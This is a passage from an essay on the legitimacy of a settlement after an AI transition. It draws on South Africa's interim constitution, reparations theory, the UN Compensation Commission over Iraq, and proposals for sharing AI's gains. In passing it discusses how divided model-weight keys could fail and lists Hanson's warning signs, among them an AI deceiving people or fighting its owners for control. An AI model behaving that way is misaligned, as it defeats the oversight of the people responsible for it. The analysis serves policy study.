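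South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 involved far higher stakes. The white minority government and the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, had been enemies for decades, and each feared what the other would do with power. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Certification of the Constitution of the Republic of South Africa 1996* (1996) calls the interim text a bridge between the old order and the new. A government of national unity would run the country while an elected assembly had two years to write and adopt the final constitution. South African History Online explains that people thought it wrong for the negotiators to write the final text themselves because they had not been elected.

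They did write 34 principles that the final text had to respect, and created a court to check that it did. The assembly finished in May 1996, hours before its deadline. In September the court refused to approve the text. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Delays S. African Constitution*, nine clauses broke the principles, and the court mainly objected that the provinces had received less power than the parties had agreed in 1993. *South Africa*, a short constitutional history, records that the assembly made changes in October, the court approved them in December, and the final constitution took effect in February 1997.

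The arrangement largely worked. Ten years after the agreement, the Peace Accords Matrix's *Interim Constitution Accord* gave it a score of 92 for how fully the parties had carried it out. Some violence continued, but none of the main parties went back to war.

The Heritage Portal points out the oddity that an unelected court judged an elected assembly's draft constitution against principles written by unelected negotiators. In South Africa those principles mostly protected rights and democracy, so few people would now object. But a winner that wrote the principles for its own successor could hide its privileges among them, and the "final" settlement would then be as much its work as the interim one.

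### Who could make the winner stop

An expiry date does not by itself ensure that anyone gives up power. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act after the September 2001 attacks, it set sixteen of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Perhaps Congress was right to do so, but the people using the powers kept them with little difficulty.

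MacAskill's draft doesn't settle what happens if the parties can't agree on new terms. If the old terms continue, the member who likes them best has a reason to make the talks fail. If the whole arrangement lapses, hospitals and power grids that rely on the project's AI might stop working, which is so terrible that no one would believe the parties would let it happen. South Africa's negotiators agreed in advance that if the assembly couldn't reach its two-thirds majority, voters would decide in a referendum, and if that failed too, they would elect a new assembly.

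An AI treaty could provide that if talks fail by the expiry date, members' voting shares change but the machines keep running. For example, it could cap each member at 40% of the votes, the limit that Intelsat eventually adopted. The United States would lose its automatic majority if the talks failed, so it would have a reason to help them succeed.

Somebody would still have to enforce the fallback. The ANC had won slightly less than the two-thirds of assembly seats it needed to write the constitution alone. It also needed white officers to keep the army loyal and foreign investors to keep the economy going. In both precedents, those who gave up power or accepted limits on it still needed the people they were dealing with. An actor with a decisive AI advantage wouldn't need others in this way unless it had earlier given them some control that it couldn't take back.

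Under the draft treaty, that control would be the other founders' parts of the encrypted weights. If the keys also stopped working on the expiry date unless six founders renewed them, the winner would need its partners' agreement to continue and could not prolong the arrangement by refusing to end it. This is a foreclosure guarantee, and it would fail in the same ways, through secret copies of the model or a new model trained without the partners. Without such a guarantee, an interim arrangement would end on time only if the people in charge wanted it to. Some might, particularly if they expected colleagues they distrusted to take over from them.

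### The case against any winner's settlement

Perhaps no terms would be good enough if the winner could withdraw them. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. For example, a slave is unfree even if the master is kind. By this standard, even if the winner shared its wealth, respected every border and kept every promise, the rest of the world would be unfree because it would be living by the winner's permission.

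If that is right, the goal should be to prevent a decisive advantage. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that people should not build AGI or superintelligence and should build other kinds of AI instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al.) proposes that countries halt dangerous advances until AI development can go ahead safely, while people keep the safe AI they already use. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to detect cheating. Scher and colleagues worry more about extinction, war and misuse than about legitimacy, but their agreement would also prevent anyone from gaining a decisive advantage.

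The great advantage of a halt over every other proposal is that governments could reverse it. If it turned out to be a mistake, they could lift it after a year, and the only loss would be that year's progress, including medical advances that might have saved many lives. Nobody could be as confident of reversing a decision to create a superintelligent project with its own army.

The other way to prevent any one actor from gaining a decisive advantage is to maintain a balance of power, and MacAskill sees some merit in this too. In Forethought's essay on improving the future, he suggests that American allies build more data centres and make more of the most advanced chips, so that no country could go through an intelligence explosion without those allies. He warns that some such measures could contribute to an arms race.

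A balance also protects some countries better than others. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept the balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland, which ceased to exist as a state in 1795. Ordinary citizens may suffer too. At a workshop described in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own people badly. Liam Patell replied with a model in which two competing states can both keep looking after their citizens. If people's work is no longer worth much to a state, how it treats them may depend on how fierce the competition is.

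The main objection to the preventive view is that it offers little guidance once prevention has failed and a coalition has a decisive advantage. The coalition could destroy its systems, but a project seven months behind would soon be in the same position. It could publish them, but that might give every government and terrorist group the means to make new weapons. Or it could give them to a wider body, which would again raise the questions about votes, vetoes and expiry dates.

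The organiser of that workshop thought nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which AGI arrives and human interests still count. That is a good reason to try hard to prevent any actor from winning, and also to have a plan in case one does. If, as Pettit holds, the wrong is living at another's mercy, the winner should give up its power over others as fast as it safely can, and a settlement is better the sooner it achieves this. MacAskill's treaty would do well by that measure if its divided weights worked, but badly if the United States could get around them.

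### How much say everyone else would have

The four tests below are consent, accountability, protection of outsiders and room for revision.

| Proposal | Who consents | Who can hold power to account | What protects outsiders | How the terms can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition of democracies | Its members | Their voters, mainly American ones | A promise, for countries in good standing | Expiry date, but no fallback |
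| Viatopia | Unspecified | Unspecified | A low risk of catastrophe | Openness to change is the main aim |
| Rule by a company | Its owners and staff | Its directors, while courts still have power over it | Nothing beyond its own policies | As those in control decide |
| Halt on superintelligence | Countries that sign | Each country's existing institutions | Their own armies and allies | Governments can lift it |

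The halt does best, if it holds. The coalition is clearly better than a company, and the repairs to its voting rules would improve it further, but it does badly on consent. Its nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's people and would hold 67% of the equity. India has nearly twice as many people as the nine combined. If every country were in good standing, India's share of the reserved 10% would be about 0.9%, just short of the 1% of investment that a country needs for a seat on the board. India could buy more, but a poor country would have to raise the money.

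MacAskill admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to stop one country from making every decision. This gives the people left out a reason to prefer the treaty to American rule, but it falls far short of a reason to accept the treaty's authority over them. They would also have some reason to doubt that this was the fairest feasible arrangement, since the countries making that judgment would be the ones that gained.

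*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a paper from the Canadian research institute CIGI, proposes a more inclusive process for reaching globally legitimate decisions about advanced AI. Under a framework convention, countries first agree on aims and procedures and add binding duties later. The climate change convention dates from 1992, and its first binding limits on emissions took effect in 2005. An AI convention that took as long would probably come too late.

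The founders could give outsiders some real power without slowing the project much. Only a few of its decisions would directly threaten other countries, such as declaring a country out of good standing, weakening the sovereignty pledge or extending the interim period. The treaty could require a majority of non-member countries to consent to these decisions, and give some of those countries parts of the encrypted weights to back up a refusal. The United States would keep its control over budgets, contracts and research. If it refused even this, other countries would learn something important about its intentions while they could still withhold the chips.

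## Compensation and sharing the gains

The draft treaty for an AGI project would reserve a tenth of the equity for countries in good standing. Those countries could see this as payment of a debt or as a gift. A creditor can dispute the amount, object to conditions and complain if the payments stop, but the recipient of a gift has no grounds to do so.

### Grounds for a debt

The usual ground for reparations is fault. Grotius held that a nation which knowingly fights an unjust war must compensate for all the losses it causes. Lazar gives two other arguments. Somebody has to bear the costs of a war, so it seems fair to put them on whoever acted wrongly. And a government that expects to pay for the damage has a reason not to attack. Bass finds the second argument in James Madison, who wanted each generation to pay for its own wars so that their greed would restrain their ambition.

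Some philosophers also treat benefit as a ground for compensation. Someone who avoids a loss by shifting it onto another person may owe that person something, even if he had good reason to do so.

Deterrence does little to restrain the side that wins. Discussing war crimes trials, Lazar points out that leaders who expect punishment only if they lose have a reason not to fight, but also a reason to make sure they win. The same is true of reparations, and a decisive advantage is the surest way to avoid paying them.

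Reparations also need a baseline. According to Walzer, the case for reparations rests on the belief that the order before the war was just and that the aggressor broke it. Nobody could restore the old economy after an AI transition, and many of the world's poorest people wouldn't want it restored.

### What a victor may take

Even an aggressor may keep some of what it has. Orend, in *Justice after War*, would leave a defeated country enough to rebuild and would generally rule out a poll tax on its civilians. Bass, who considers only clear cases of aggression, wants compensation to come as far as possible from people who supported the war or profited from it, such as the owners of the Krupp arms firm in Germany. He would also take the bank accounts of fallen dictators. Because these sources would rarely cover the damage, he allows some general taxation as part of what a defeated country owes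 in return for keeping its sovereignty. But he sees little point in taxing Afghans to rebuild lower Manhattan after the September 11 attacks.

Bass insists that reparations should be for compensation, never revenge. As an example of how easily a victor's public forgets this, he cites a March 1945 Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans said that three or four million German men should spend two or three years rebuilding Soviet cities.

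The victor may have to pay too. Bass thinks a government that starts a war, even for a good cause, has a greater duty to rebuild than one that fought in self-defence. If it spends the defeated country's own money, such as its oil income, people there must share in the decisions. A coalition that disarmed its rivals to make the world safer would have the same duties.

### Lazar's case against putting compensation first

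Lazar accepts that compensation works well in peacetime, when the harm is limited and a court can find out who caused it, but he has four objections to making it a priority after a war.

The debt owed for a war's harms has no natural limit. The worst harms are deaths, and Lazar thinks proper payment for each would run to millions of dollars. At $3 million each, 20,000 deaths would cost $60 billion, not counting damage to property. The just side would owe money as well. Someone who breaks into a cabin to survive a storm and burns the furniture does nothing wrong on balance, but still owes the owner for it. By the same reasoning, a country defending itself owes something to the civilians it kills. Lazar thinks it also owes something to many of the enemy soldiers it kills, since some are no guiltier than civilians and pose hardly any threat. A settlement that made only the aggressor pay, and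 only for ruined buildings, would imply that only the owners of those buildings had been wronged.

But a debt can be real even if nobody can pay it in full. When a company goes bankrupt, for example, courts decide which creditors come first and pay them from what is left.

Lazar also objects that compensation would go to the wrong people. A rich landowner whose fields are destroyed has lost property worth far more than a slum-dweller's flattened shack, but the landowner still has a house, while the slum-dweller may be homeless and hungry. People with education and lawyers are better at filing claims, and if property was unfairly divided before the war, compensation restores that unfair division. Lazar would give resources to the worst off first, because they gain most from each dollar and because helping them matters more morally.

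The money would also come from the wrong people. Taxes fall on citizens who opposed the war, and on children through their parents. Germans were still paying for the First World War in 2010. Taking a country's oil, or a fortune its dictator stole from the people, is no better, because both belong to all its citizens. Bass replies that if the aggressor's people don't pay, the victims will have to, and they are innocent as well. That is a good reply if one of the two countries must pay the whole bill, but Lazar would share it among all the countries that can afford it.

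His remaining objection is that working out who owes what reopens old quarrels. Someone has to review each bombing, and each side will accuse the other. Even Grotius thought that sovereigns making peace should give up claims to property as punishment, or else "peace would be no peace". But symbolic concessions had a calming effect in the experiments with Israelis and Palestinians, which suggests that silence can also prolong a quarrel.

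Two of these objections depend heavily on scarcity. After most wars there isn't enough money both to feed the hungry and to pay compensation claims, so one of the two has to wait. A winner with an automated economy could probably do both, and Lazar's case for putting need first would then affect only the order in which people were paid. The danger of reopening old quarrels would remain, however rich the winner was.

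### Debts without wrongdoing

Lazar treats the just side's debts as a reason to doubt the whole idea of compensation after war, but the philosopher Saba Bazargan-Forward thinks the just side should pay them. In *Compensation & Proportionality in War* (2017), Bazargan-Forward imagines a runaway trolley heading for a dozen trapped people. They divert it by throwing a rock at a switch, and on the other track it cuts off a stranger's arm. They were justified in saving their own lives, but the stranger can still demand compensation from them. The same would be true if their hired bodyguard had pulled the switch.

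In a war, the aggressor owes this debt first, because it created the situation in which the defender had to harm bystanders. If the aggressor can't pay, the debt passes to the defender, because it harmed the bystanders to protect itself. Bazargan-Forward also defends a more controversial version, in which the debt also passes to the defender if the aggressor can pay but refuses. The defender may then reclaim the money from the aggressor. Such payments can save lives, because many war deaths come after the fighting. He cites an estimate that recent conflicts killed about four people indirectly for each one killed directly.

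Bazargan-Forward (2026) argues in *Compensation and Necessity in War* that failing to compensate victims can make the attack itself unjust. He reasons that force is permissible only if no less harmful option would work about as well. Attacking and then compensating the victims does less harm than attacking without compensating them, so a country that could pay but doesn't has chosen the more harmful option. He compares such an attack to eating in a restaurant, which is permissible only if one then pays. The United States has made "condolence payments" to some of the foreign civilians it harmed, but it describes the payments as sympathy and denies that it owes anything. Most civilians harmed by its strikes in places with few or no American ground troops got nothing.

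Bazargan-Forward argues that we have to judge the attack and the refusal to pay together. One could object that the attack was permissible and only the refusal was wrong, but one could just as well say that the attack was wrong, given that no payment would follow. This argument is convincing when a government attacks with no intention of paying. It is less convincing when a government that meant to pay loses an election and its successor refuses, since it seems odd that the new government could make the old one's attack unjust.

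Bazargan-Forward thinks that if an attacker has made it clear that it won't compensate bystanders, and nobody could make it pay later, others may use proportionate force to stop the attack. Nobody could make an actor with a decisive AI advantage pay, so a coalition that is about to disable a dangerous foreign project should put the compensation money in foreign hands first if it wants others to accept its action.

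### The UN Compensation Commission

The largest modern attempt to compensate the victims of a war was slow, but it suggests that compensation is more feasible than Lazar thinks. In 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council held Iraq liable for the direct losses that its invasion caused to foreign people, companies and governments. Iraq accepted this. The Council set up the UN Compensation Commission to judge the claims and a fund to pay them. The Commission sorted the claims into six categories.

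| Category | Successful claims | Total awarded ($ billion) | Average award | Share of the amount claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: people who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait | 852,499 | 3.1 | $3,700 | 91% |
| B: serious injury, or the death of a close relative | 3,935 | 0.01 | $3,400 | 67% |
| C: individual losses up to $100,000 | 672,519 | 5.2 | $7,700 | 45% |
| D: individual losses above $100,000 | 10,673 | 3.5 | $330,000 | 20% |
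| E: companies | 3,703 | 26.4 | $7.1 million | About a third |
| F: governments and international organisations | 290 | 14.1 | $49 million | About 6% |

The Commission's final report, sent to the Security Council with *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council* (Gaffey, 2022), describes how the Commission handled nearly 2.7 million claims. It could not check every small claim individually, so it paid fixed sums in category A ($2,500 for a person and $5,000 for a family) and used mass-processing methods for categories A and C. It examined the larger claims one by one. By 2005 it had awarded $52.4 billion, 15% of the $352.5 billion claimants had requested.

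The money came from Iraq's oil exports. The UN Compensation Commission's *The Compensation Fund* gives the share as 30% at first, 25% from December 2000 and 5% from May 2003, after the American invasion. With Kuwait's support, the Commission let Iraq stop paying for about three years while it was fighting Islamic State. Payments resumed in 2018 at 0.5% of oil income and rose to 3% in 2020.

The Commission paid small claims first. It began by giving each successful claimant in categories A, B and C up to $2,500, and it had paid category B in full by the end of 1996. Claimants in every category then received up to $100,000. The Commission did not start making multi-million-dollar payments to companies and governments until October 2000, after it had settled the A and C claims that arrived on time. It made its last payment, $629 million, on 13 January 2022, nearly 31 years after the war, not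 in 2007 as Lazar states.

Lazar was largely right about who would get the money. Individuals made up 99.7% of the successful claimants, but companies and governments received 78% of the total. The largest award, $14.7 billion, went to the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation for damage after Iraqi troops set fire to oil wells, according to The Daily Tribune's *Iraq pays last chunk of $52.4 billion Gulf War reparations*. That is more than all the individuals received together. The order of payment made this less unfair, because most individuals had their money two decades before the oil company was fully paid.

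The Commission avoided an unlimited debt by counting only direct losses and tying payments to Iraq's income. But it left out many victims. Iraqis could not claim, so a family in Baghdad that lost someone to a coalition bomb got nothing. This is the inconsistency Lazar criticizes. People could claim only through a government or, if they had no government to act for them, through a UN agency. Egypt's central bank filed a joint claim for more than 900,000 workers. The Commission accepted about 224,000 of their claims and awarded an average of $377 each.

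Innocent people certainly paid. Nearly four-fifths of the awards went to Kuwait, a much richer country, and Iraqis who were not yet born in 1990 helped to pay for them. Lazar adds that Saddam Hussein refused to sell oil because of the 30% deduction and let his people suffer. Later cuts to the deduction eased the burden on Iraqis but made claimants wait longer. The Commission never paid interest, so compensation paid in 2022 for damage done in 1991 was worth about half what it would have been worth in 1991.

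The process doesn't seem to have reopened the quarrel between the two countries. Iraq had accepted liability at the start, so the panels had to decide only what each claimant had lost. Gaffey, who was president of the Commission's governing council and so not a neutral source, credits it with helping to reconcile the two countries. Kuwait's willingness to let Iraq postpone its payments is some evidence for his view. The Commission was also cheap to run, at $426 million, or 0.8% of the awards, though this excludes what claimants spent on their claims and the fees of up to 3% that governments could deduct.

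A settlement after an AI transition could copy the fixed sums, the order of payment and the link to income from Iraq's compensation scheme, but not the enforcement. The Security Council was able to take a share of Iraq's oil income because Iraq had lost the war and was under sanctions. A winner with a decisive advantage would pay what it owed only for as long as it wanted to, unless it had already given up control of the funds.

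### Four claims after an AI transition

Four groups might ask a winner for compensation, and the grounds for reparations support some of their claims more strongly than others. The table also includes need, which Lazar would put first.

| Claimants | Fault | Benefit | Deterrence | Need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the winner coerced or sabotaged | Strong, unless the winner was justified | Strong | Strong, if agreed in advance | Varies |
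| People who lost their livelihoods | Weak | Moderate | None | Strong |
| People whose work trained the systems | Only if developers broke the rules | Strong | Weak | Varies |
| Everyone exposed to catastrophic risk | Strong | Moderate | Strong, if agreed in advance | Varies |

Sabotaged states have the most familiar kind of claim. If the coalition wrecked a peaceful rival's $20 billion chip factory, it owes the rival a new factory and the income lost in the meantime. Full compensation would put the rival where it would have been without the sabotage, which is harder to work out if the rival might have won the race. Even if it had a 20% chance of gaining a decisive advantage itself, it has no claim to a fifth of the winner's gains, because nobody has a right to rule everyone else and so the rival didn't lose one. It did lose the power to refuse bad terms. Money can't replace that, but a share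 of control over the winner's AI systems might.

If the sabotage was justified because the project endangered millions of people, the project's owners are in the aggressor's position and have little ground for complaint. A hospital that relied on the same data centre is a bystander, and on Bazargan-Forward's view it has a claim first against the owners and then against the coalition.

People who lose their livelihoods to AI are harmed, but usually nobody has wronged them. A translator has no right to keep being paid for work that a machine does for less. Deterrence doesn't justify compensating her either, since there is no reason to discourage useful machines. She has a better claim to a share of the benefit, because her employer gains the salary she loses, though competition may pass much of that gain on to customers. Her strongest claim is based on need, but need doesn't justify paying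 people in proportion to what they used to earn. That would give a lawyer who had earned $200,000 eight times as much as a cleaner who had earned $25,000, and nothing to a teenager who will never find a first job. Need instead supports a roughly equal income for everyone. It also applies across borders. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job to a system in California that her own government has no power to tax.

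People whose work trained the systems can show that developers benefited from it, since language models could not exist without the text that people wrote. Their loss is often harder to show. Someone who posted recipes online is no worse off because a model learned from them, while an illustrator may lose commissions to a model trained on her drawings. If a developer broke the rules, its fault is another reason for compensation. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, for downloading pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

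Extending such payments to everyone who ever wrote something online would be nearly impossible. A model couldn't be trained without their combined writing, but removing any one person's would hardly change it, which suggests paying contributors as a group. However, if shares depended on how much each person had written, the least would go to people who can't read or whose languages hardly appear on the internet, many of whom are among the world's poorest.

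The claim of people exposed to catastrophic risk is the broadest, because it belongs to everyone alive. If a developer knowingly ran a system that had a 1% chance of killing everyone, it wronged them even if nothing happened. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, the developer would owe each person $100,000, or $800 trillion for eight billion people, which is about seven times the world's yearly output. No developer could pay that, and if the catastrophe happened, nobody would be left to compensate. Paying afterwards also would not make running the system permissible. Bazargan-Forward argues that imposing a risk on people who never had the chance to refuse it wrongs them even if they are fully compensated.

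Deterrence can do more here if the rules exist in advance. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that a developer whose AI causes harm should pay damages of

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm, M is a fixed extra amount, F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is the number of warning signs that contributed. Hanson lists eight signs, including self-improvement, deliberate deception and an AI fighting its owners for control. If M were $10 million and F were 2, an accident that did $40 million of damage and involved three of the signs would cost the developer $400 million. This would make near misses very expensive, and developers might have to carry insurance. But it can't deter a danger that gives no smaller warning first, and it works only while courts have power over the developer. A better remedy for past exposure may be a say in whether anyone takes such a risk again.

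### Promises to share

Most proposals for sharing AI's gains aim to spread the money widely without addressing who owes what. An early one was the Windfall Clause, which the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published in 2020. An AI company would promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, for example those above 1% of the world's output, now a little over $1 trillion a year. The promise would cost little to make because such profits were unlikely, and it would bind the company before it had much to lose.

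OpenAI tried something similar and later abandoned it. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company. The non-profit may be better off, since its stake is valuable even if the profits never reach the old cap. But the original promise was still open to renegotiation when very large profits had become easier to imagine.

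The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes open global investment, in which companies would develop AGI under the regulation of their home governments, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. This would need no new world body and little public money, and current shareholders would have less reason to resist it than to resist nationalisation. Either the company or its government could block a dangerous step.

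The main moral objection is that this would enormously reward founders and early investors, some of whom critics blame for increasing the risk to everyone else. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $1 billion in an early funding round to about $170 billion in a round it planned in 2025. Defenders of the model reply that these people invested under the existing rules, and that a government shouldn't confiscate their gains afterwards. It could still tax them, for example with an extra 10% on incomes above $1 trillion. This is a fair answer to the charge that the investors broke a rule, but most of the people who bore the risk had no part in making the rules.

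Open global investment also favours people with savings. If shares rose a hundredfold, someone who had bought $10,000 worth would have $1 million, while someone who couldn't afford any would gain nothing. A government could buy shares for its citizens, but the poorest governments could buy the least.

A leading country could also trade benefits for safety commitments. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe sketches a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI at home and keep dangerous systems from spreading. In return, they would share in the gains, partly to compensate them for the burden of regulation. The leader might offer money, new medicines, better defences against biological attack or supervised use of its best models.

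The benefits that are safest for the leader to share are mostly ones it can take back. If a country used the leader's models over the internet, the leader could cut off access within seconds. It could never recall a copy of a model's weights, and handing one over could help a rival catch up or let criminals misuse the model. A rival asked to give up its own advanced AI would probably also want a share of power that the leader couldn't take back, such as weapons for its own defence or a vote on how the leader used its systems.

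These trades are also a poor way to give countries what they are owed. A country that the winner sabotaged should not have to promise anything to get the damage repaired. A poor country with no AI programme to give up would have little to trade, even though its people faced the same risks as everyone else.

### Income and assets

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares schemes by how much control they give people over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and companies that would produce most income once AI did most work. Two schemes might pay a person the same amount each year but leave her in very different positions if those in power changed their minds about paying her.

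| Scheme | What people receive | How they could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of the machines | The owners stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | The government stops paying, or can no longer tax the owners |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital the government owns | The government keeps the dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Courts stop protecting their ownership |
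| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, and a device that can shut down some of the machines | Someone disables the device or replaces the machines |

Alaska's state fund invests oil money and pays every resident a yearly dividend. The state constitution protects the fund but not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could. A resident who had owned shares directly would have kept the whole dividend.

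Relying on government payments is a worry because democracy may have depended on governments needing their people. Industrial workers could read, lived close together and could stop production by going on strike, which helped them win the vote and the welfare state. If robots did the work, a strike would achieve nothing. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too pessimistic, because rich countries still support many people whose labour isn't worth much, especially the elderly. But pensioners can vote and have working relatives, and today's governments still need the workers who expect to become pensioners themselves. The treatment of pensioners is therefore weak evidence of how a winner that needed nobody would behave.

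Trammell and Ho also suggest three reasons why a government shouldn't simply give people cash and let them buy capital if they want it. People may save too little, concentrated ownership may threaten everyone's freedom, and a large fund may get better terms than millions of small investors. Russia's privatisation in the 1990s supports the first two. The government gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, but many people soon sold theirs for very little, and a small group of businessmen ended up owning much of the economy. Shares meant to protect people for life should probably be impossible to sell or borrow against.

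Legal ownership is enough protection against a government that obeys its courts, but a winner that ignores them could edit the share register. Kill switches are meant to solve this problem by giving owners physical control of the machines, though Trammell and Ho offer them mainly as an extreme case and warn of the danger to vital services. If each of a hundred million citizens could switch off an equal part of the country's machines, one person acting alone would have no effect, but ten million acting together could stop a tenth of production. This would give citizens back something like the power to strike, unless the winner had spare machines or could stop people from organising.

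For people in other countries, the equivalent would be the earlier proposals to hold chips abroad or divide the model weights, which have the same weaknesses.

An asset that nobody can withdraw is also hard to redistribute if the first division turns out to be unfair. Permanent shares for everyone alive on a certain date would exclude everyone born later, unless they inherited some. One solution is to return each share to a common pool when its holder dies, then give it to a newborn child. Digital citizens would create the same problem for this pool as they would for votes allocated by population.
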